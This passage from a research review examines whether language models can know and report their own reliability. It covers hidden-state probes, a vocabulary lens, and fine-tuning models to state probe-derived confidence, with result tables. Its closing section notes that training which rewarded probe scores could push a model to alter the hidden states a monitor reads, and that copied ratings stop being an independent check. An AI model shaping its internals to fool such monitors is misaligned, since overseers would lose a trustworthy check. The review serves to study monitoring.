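h_ℓ is a hidden state at that layer, and h_final is the last layer's hidden state at the same token or a later one. The derivative measures how much h_final changes when h_ℓ changes. The method averages this derivative over 1,000 ordinary texts, multiplies a new hidden state by the average, and applies the model's usual final step for turning hidden states into word probabilities. The output is a list of words that the hidden state generally makes the model more likely to say, now or later.

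Suppose a hidden state has two entries, x and y. Increasing x generally makes the model more likely to write "unsure", while changing y has no average effect on its words. The lens will detect x and miss y, but a probe could still predict errors perfectly from y. The model might even use the information in y within a particular task, but that information would not be generally available for it to report.

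When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lens showed the words "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. Such representations seem to matter for the model's reasoning. When the researchers suppressed them, the model still wrote fluently and understood its input, but it had trouble with more complex reasoning that it did not write out. They conclude that the model can report and reason with only a small part of its internal processing.

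The lens is approximate, and in its basic form it finds only concepts that correspond to a single token. A representation that raises the probability of "unsure" may not be the model's assessment of itself, since the model might be about to describe an unsure character in a story. A researcher could apply the method to reliability by checking whether words such as "unsure" or "wrong" rank higher before a model's errors than before its correct answers. If they did not, but a probe still separated errors from correct answers, the model might not be able to readily put the probe's signal into words.

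### From a used signal to knowledge

Each study supports claims about the particular signal it measured:

| Study | Signal | Present | Used | Reportable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moran and Whiting | ability to answer a question | hidden states not tested | not tested | a shared estimate of difficulty, but nothing clearly specific to one model |
| Li and colleagues | morality and general variation between sentences | yes | prompts can shift it | models predict the labels, but could do so from the text |
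| Singh and colleagues, injection tests | a concept added to the hidden states | yes, because the researchers added it | it affects the reply | only as something unusual |
| *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* | confidence in an answer | yes | probably | partly |
| Ackerman, Delegate Game | uncertainty about an answer | inferred from token probabilities | yes, weakly | not tested |
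| Ackerman, Second Chance Game | the answer the model would give | inferred from behaviour | yes, in some models | not tested |
| *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* | concepts that a model is ready to mention | yes | yes | yes, in the sense that they influence its words |

The argument for self-knowledge requires all its premises to hold for the same signal in the same model. Gemma 3 27B acted on its confidence in an experiment where correctness was barely decodable. Some of the best correctness probes worked on answers that researchers had supplied. Steering along a correctness direction can change how often a model is right, but a signal that influences an answer need not estimate whether the answer is reliable.

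Even if one signal met all three premises, whether the model knew its own reliability would depend on how strictly "know" is defined. Singh and colleagues describe a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the size of a hidden state passes a threshold. The rule could be accurate and would respond to the system's own state, but it would involve no more self-monitoring than a smoke alarm does. By the looser standard of Nelson and Narens, a model might count as knowing if information about its answer reached a process that could change what it did next. Koriat's work suggests that this information could come from cues rather than from a direct reading of what the model has stored.

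Singh and colleagues suggest evidence that would support the stronger claim. For reliability, this would mean that a representation of "I am probably wrong" should respond to errors with different causes, such as a popular misconception and an arithmetic slip. The model should use this representation to hedge, check or withhold an answer. The signal should also be separable from the cues that usually accompany errors, staying low for a rare name the model knows well and rising for a familiar question it is about to get wrong.

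## Training a model to report its internal signal

A model's stated confidence can be inaccurate for two reasons. Its hidden states may contain a good estimate of whether the answer is right that the model fails to report, or they may contain no such estimate. Fine-tuning (training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples) can help tell these apart. If the model has the estimate but doesn't report it, a modest amount of training should fix this, and the improvement should carry over to new topics. If the estimate is missing, training can only teach the model which kinds of question it tends to get right, so the improvement should be limited to familiar topics.

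Recent studies support each explanation in part. Models can learn to report how undecided they are between answers, and this ability carries over to new topics. They seem to learn about their confident errors only on questions close to the training data.

### From a probe score to a training example

Miao and Ungar changed a model's ratings by steering, which requires access to the hidden states every time the model runs. Fine-tuning requires that access only while researchers prepare the training data. *Learning to Generate Verbalized Confidences*, an early example, used held-out data to turn a model's uncertainty estimates into realistic probabilities, then wrote those probabilities into training examples. *Making LLMs Say What They Know* took its targets from a probe instead. Probes separated right from wrong answers with AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.88 in seven of its eight models, while average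 stated confidence was about 95% to 99%.

Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, did this with two models that reason in writing before they answer, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B. They call the method self-distillation, because the training examples come from the model's own answers. It has six steps:

1. Ask the model to reason about a factual question, then give an answer and a confidence from 1 to 100.
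2. Take the hidden state at the last token before the final answer, and train a logistic probe to predict whether the answer is right. The researchers used 10,000 trivia questions.
3. Freeze the probe, have the model answer each training question 20 times, and score every response.
4. Replace the model's stated confidence with the probe's score as a percentage, rounded to a whole number from 1 to 100. Change any confidence figure in the written reasoning to match, and leave all other text alone.
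5. Have another language model read the edited responses and keep only those whose wording fits the new number. A response that says "definitely true" next to a confidence of 35 would fail.
6. Fine-tune a model on 10,000 of the edited responses.

One question asked which UK city was the first European City of Culture, in 1990. The answer is Glasgow, but Qwen wrote "York" with a confidence of 85. The probe's score was 0.665, so the researchers changed the 85 to 66 and left "York" in place. The new figure is still far too high for a wrong answer. The answer key influences the training targets only through the probe.

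A probe can rank answers well and still give inaccurate percentages, so its calibration matters too. On four sets of factual questions, the Qwen probe was better calibrated than the model's own ratings. The probe's expected calibration error (ECE) was at most 0.078, while the ratings had an ECE of at least 0.178 on every set.

### How far the repair carries

The table gives Qwen3-14B's results on new trivia questions and its average results on three other sets of factual questions. Recalibration uses trivia questions to fit a mapping from the original ratings to new ones, without changing the model. *ConfTuner* is an earlier fine-tuning method that uses no probe. It trains the final rating with a scoring rule, here one based on the Brier score.

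| Source of the rating | ECE, trivia | AUROC, trivia | ECE, other sets | AUROC, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.178 | 0.825 | 0.542 | 0.715 |
| Original ratings, recalibrated | 0.013 | 0.825 | 0.274 | 0.714 |
| Trained on success rates | 0.093 | 0.878 | 0.227 | 0.747 |
| Trained with *ConfTuner* | 0.048 | 0.913 | 0.125 | 0.815 |
| Trained on probe scores | 0.024 | 0.928 | 0.113 | 0.783 |
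| Trained on each question's average probe score | 0.012 | 0.930 | 0.099 | 0.785 |

On trivia, recalibration improved the ratings' calibration as much as any training did, but it could not improve their ranking. On the other question sets, its ECE was more than twice that of the model trained on probe scores. Ministral showed a similar pattern, with ECE on the other sets falling from 0.634 to 0.140 after training on probe scores. When the researchers repeated the fine-tuning on Qwen without changing the ratings, ECE on the other sets stayed at 0.522, so the gain came from the new ratings and not from fine-tuning itself.

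This is what the readout explanation predicts, at least for short factual questions. The probe is not essential, however. *ConfTuner* ranked answers from the other sets better without one, although Xi and colleagues ran it only once. Its stated confidence was less consistent. About a fifth of the responses also stated a confidence within the reasoning, and in 28% of those the final rating differed from it by more than 20 points, compared with 0.1% when training used probe targets.

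The probe mostly detects whether the model can answer a question correctly at all. Among Qwen's answers to the same question, the probe's AUROC was only 0.650, and picking the highest-scoring answer worked about as well as taking the most common one. That explains why replacing each answer's score with the question's average helped slightly. A model trained this way would probably be little better at choosing between "BMW" and "Volvo Buses". The signal may also partly reflect general question difficulty. A baseline built from reasoning length, signs of hesitation, the original rating and token probability did much worse than the trained model, but the main comparison did not include a second model's confidence.

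Xi and colleagues also calculated a success rate for each training question, the share of the model's sampled answers that were right. These rates estimated the model's accuracy on further attempts better than the probe did, yet training on them produced a worse-calibrated model. To find out why, they combined the ranking of the questions from one set of targets with the values from the other. Targets with the probe's ranking and the success rates' values gave an ECE of 0.145 on the other question sets. The reverse combination gave 0.233, so most of the probe's advantage came from its ranking.

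They suggest that a probe score depends only on what is in the hidden state, so the trained model can learn to reproduce it for new questions. Success rates also vary for reasons that the hidden state doesn't reflect, and a model can only memorise that variation for each question. If they are right, both predictions should hold in a single experiment.

### Predicting the score before solving

A probe that reads a finished answer has more information than one that reads only the question. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) measured the difference and tried to recover some of it, using nine question sets and five open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. One probe read the hidden state just before the model stated how likely it was to solve a problem, and the other read it after the model had answered, just before it rated that answer.

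Kale then trained a third predictor, which uses the same earlier hidden state as the first probe but is trained on the second probe's scores instead of right-or-wrong labels. If tᵢ is the second probe's score for question i and ĉᵢ is the third predictor's output, training minimises Σ(ĉᵢ − tᵢ)². Once trained, the predictor needs only the question, so the model doesn't have to write an answer. The table shows AUROCs averaged over the five models.

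| Questions | Probe before solving | Distilled predictor | Probe after solving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 0.696 | 0.731 | 0.756 |
| Logic | 0.628 | 0.696 | 0.722 |
| Mathematics | 0.634 | 0.652 | 0.668 |

By these averages, the distilled predictor recovered 58%, 72% and 53% of the gap between the two probes. The paper gives 66%, 59% and 32%, perhaps because it averages over individual models.

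The distilled predictor reads the same hidden states as the first probe, so its advantage must come from better training targets rather than extra information about the new question. With a right-or-wrong label, a lucky guess counts as a full success, while a score of 0.6 is closer to the real chance of a correct answer. This fits what Xi and colleagues found about targets that a model can learn.

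Kale also reports that the method works with as few as 25 training examples. That overstates its efficiency, because the later probe had already learned from the full training set, while the competing early probe had only the 25 labels.

The predictors carried over between question sets of the same type, such as two sets of factual questions. They did not carry over reliably between factual recall, logic and mathematics, which fits the missing-information explanation better. The method also produces only an external signal and does not change the confidence the model states.

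### A failed plan and a later rescue

Fine-tuning can also fail because of the training examples. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) preregistered the methods and success criteria for an experiment on Gemma 3 4B. Before training, the model gave near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of trivia questions, and its ratings had an AUROC of 0.554. Probes of its hidden states reached as high as 0.837, so the model seemed to have plenty of information to report.

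The model answered each of 2,000 training questions ten times. The number of right answers set the target confidence for that question, from 5% for none to 95% for ten. The target therefore measures the model's success rate, not the self-consistency in the paper's title, and computing it requires an answer key. A model that gave the same wrong answer all ten times would be perfectly self-consistent but would get a target of 5%.

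The planned training set included only questions where the model's most common answer was right, to avoid teaching it wrong answers. That left 1,107 questions, nearly all with high confidence targets, so the model had almost no examples of low confidence to learn from. Its AUROC fell to 0.509 and its accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%. The preregistered rules required stopping after this result.

Cacioli then put the other 893 questions back, and the AUROC was 0.774, compared with 0.701 for token entropy. A control that kept the same answers but shuffled the targets among questions had an AUROC of 0.501, so the match between questions and targets mattered. But Cacioli made this change after the failure and tested it on only one model, in one training run.

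The improved ratings were also crude. The model gave 5% or 95% to nearly every answer, but those answers were right 22.3% and 77.1% of the time, so both ratings were off by about 17 or 18 percentage points. Accuracy fell to 49.7%, almost the same drop as in the failed version, so leaving out the wrong answers did not prevent it. Some of the improvement in AUROC could therefore come from the model giving different answers, for which right and wrong are easier to tell apart, rather than from better judgement of the old ones.

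Cacioli estimates that training preserved about three-quarters of the discrimination in the ten-sample success rate, which had an AUROC of 0.999. Counting only the AUROC above chance (0.5), training preserved 55%. The 0.999 is also a generous standard, because the number of times a model answers a question correctly naturally predicts whether its next answer will be right.

On MMLU, which was absent from the training data, AUROC rose slightly, from 0.535 to 0.616. Accuracy rose much more, from 54.2% to 77.4%, but this is hard to interpret because the original, trained and control models wrote their answers in different formats, and Cacioli scored each with a program suited to its format. The control model mostly wrote long explanations, and its program could extract an answer from only 66 of 498 replies. The MMLU results are at best weak evidence that the repair carries over to new material.

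### Accuracy near the training questions, consistency further away

*LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, from September 2026, gives the most direct test of the two predictions. The researchers trained ten open-weight models on each of five datasets and tested every trained model on all five. Two datasets were versions of MMLU-Pro, with four and ten answer options. One contained medical exam questions, and two contained arithmetic questions such as "What is 48213 * 87?", also with four and ten options.

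The test questions came from topics left out of training entirely. The MMLU-Pro training set, for instance, had no questions on philosophy, history or computer science. In arithmetic, the test topic was easy multiplication, which closely resembles the harder multiplication and easy addition in the training data.

For each question, accuracy was the probability that the original model gave to the right option. Consistency measured how far the model concentrated its probability on any one option, right or wrong:

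consistency = 1 − H / ln M

Consistency is 1 − H/ln M, where H is the entropy over the options and M is the number of options. Suppose a model gives 97% to one of four options and 1% to each of the others. H is 0.168 and ln 4 is 1.386, so consistency is 0.88. Accuracy is 0.97 if the favoured option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong, but consistency is 0.88 in both cases.

The researchers added a linear readout to the end of the network and trained it together with a small set of extra weights. The training target was always accuracy, which the readout estimated from the question and options before the model answered. Across the test sets, these estimates correlated with accuracy at 0.73, compared with 0.04 for the original models' stated confidence. The improvement partly reflects a change of method, because the trained estimate is a number from the readout, while the original models stated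 a percentage in words.

To find out what the estimates followed, they subtracted two correlations:

Δr = r(estimate, accuracy) − r(estimate, consistency)

A positive value means that the estimates follow accuracy more closely.

| Trained on | Tested on | Average Δr |
|---|---|---|
| arithmetic | the held-out arithmetic topic | +0.27 |
| arithmetic | MMLU-Pro and medical questions | −0.14 |
| MMLU-Pro or medical questions | held-out topics from the same dataset | −0.12 |
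| MMLU-Pro or medical questions | all five datasets | −0.13 |

In arithmetic, Qwen3.5-9B's estimates correlated almost perfectly with accuracy (r = 0.99). On held-out medical topics, they correlated more strongly with consistency (r = 0.94) than with accuracy (r = 0.81), and they were much too high on questions where the model reliably chose the same wrong option. Models trained on the other datasets also gave estimates that followed consistency on arithmetic, so arithmetic is not special in itself. Across all test questions, the further a question was from its nearest training questions in an embedding space, the more the estimate tended to follow consistency (r = 0.49).

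A model trained to predict accuracy could follow consistency only because it lacks a better signal. Suppose it answers 100 questions with equal consistency and gets 70 right. If it can't tell which 70, estimating 70% for every question minimizes squared error, so its estimates will rise and fall with consistency. It could identify the 30 errors only if it had specific experience with similar questions.

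The order of learning fits this account. Consistency tracking appeared early in training and then stayed stable. On MMLU-Pro and the medical questions, accuracy tracking developed later and only on the training questions.

Consistency can be computed from a network's final output, so a readout at the end might just have copied it. To test this, the researchers retrained everything with the readout halfway through the network. The readout tracked consistency about as well as before, but its advantage for accuracy in arithmetic fell from +0.27 to +0.02. Information about consistency must therefore exist well before the output, while the learned advantage for accuracy seems to depend on later layers.

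The readout explanation is right about consistency, which the hidden states contain and training can bring out for almost any question, while the missing-information explanation is right about confident errors. A confidence report that follows consistency is still useful, particularly for closed models whose token probabilities users can't see, but it adds little for someone who has those probabilities. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models to state calibrated confidence. It found improvements on unseen tasks and suggests that the models gained a general awareness of confidence. However, reports that follow consistency could show the same improvement without detecting any more confident errors.

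People may be fairly similar. The paper cites a 2021 experiment by Caziot and Mamassian, in which people's confidence in what they saw tracked how consistent their choices were more closely than how accurate they were.

The result applies only partly to stated confidence. The models never wrote their trained estimates as text, and the extra weights left the network unable to answer questions, so in effect an altered copy of each model predicted how the original would do. The questions were also all multiple-choice, with no written reasoning.

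### From delegating to reporting

Another test of the readout explanation is to train one kind of behaviour and measure another. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models*, a paper for an ICML 2026 workshop, did this with Llama-3.1-8B and the Delegate Game, in which the model answers a question or passes it to a teammate. In most of the models Ackerman tested, choices in this game followed token entropy more closely than confidence ratings did, so the choices may be a good source of training examples.

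The training examples contained only choices to answer or delegate, with no confidence figures. Yet after training, the model's stated confidence matched its uncertainty over the answer options more closely than before. A model that had only learned which numbers to write for which questions would not show this transfer, so the choice to delegate and the stated confidence probably draw on the same estimate. That estimate could still partly reflect general question difficulty.

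The hidden states support the same interpretation. After training, a linear probe could more easily recover the model's uncertainty about its answer from the hidden states where the model reported its confidence. Changing the relevant directions changed the reported confidence but left accuracy largely intact. The standard throughout was the model's uncertainty between options, measured in a separate attempt at the question, so these results provide little information about errors the model makes with confidence. The same is true of the results for consistency.

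### Losing an independent check

Before training, a probe and a stated rating can disagree, which can be a reason to check an answer. If the model has learned its ratings from the probe, agreement between the two is no longer separate evidence. For the City of Culture question, the probe gave the wrong answer, "York", 0.665 and the training example gave it 66%. The second figure repeats the probe's mistake, so it is not independent support for the answer.

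Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers. A probe misses 20 of them and a second check misses 50. If their misses are independent, about 10 wrong answers should get past both. If the second check is instead a rating that copies the probe perfectly, it misses the same 20 and catches no wrong answers that the probe didn't already catch.

Models trained to report a probe's score reproduce it closely but imperfectly. On the quarter of trivia answers where Qwen's original rating most exceeded the probe's score, the trained model's ratings were within 0.16 of the probe's score on average. Trained models also reproduce errors in their training targets. Xi and colleagues trained another version on how often the model repeated each answer. On 13.4% of questions, those targets were far below the probe's scores and underestimated accuracy by 0.38, and the trained model made the same error. When Qwen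 gave the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question in every order of the options, the probe's score still averaged 0.67, and ratings trained on it also stayed high.

Little is lost if the original ratings were nearly useless as a check, and on MMLU Qwen had rated almost everything near 0.9. Agreement among sampled answers and a second model's assessment can still serve as checks. The greater risk may be to users. Xi and colleagues point out that people may trust a well-calibrated model more readily, which makes its remaining errors more harmful.

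There is little direct evidence on whether the original probe stays accurate after such training. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the hidden states may differ from those the probe was trained on. Xi and colleagues had to choose their probes again even when they only sampled answers with more randomness, moving from layer 20 to layer 24 for Ministral. The workshop study gives some evidence that training can make uncertainty easier to decode, but it concerns uncertainty between options rather than correctness, and a new probe may work where the old one would fail.

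How the probe is used in training probably affects whether it stays reliable. In self-distillation, the probe scores existing answers once and the model learns to copy those scores, so training doesn't reward the model for changing the hidden states that the probe reads. Training that directly rewarded high probe scores would reward such changes. In either case, a developer who wants to keep using the probe would need to test it on newly marked answers from the trained model.
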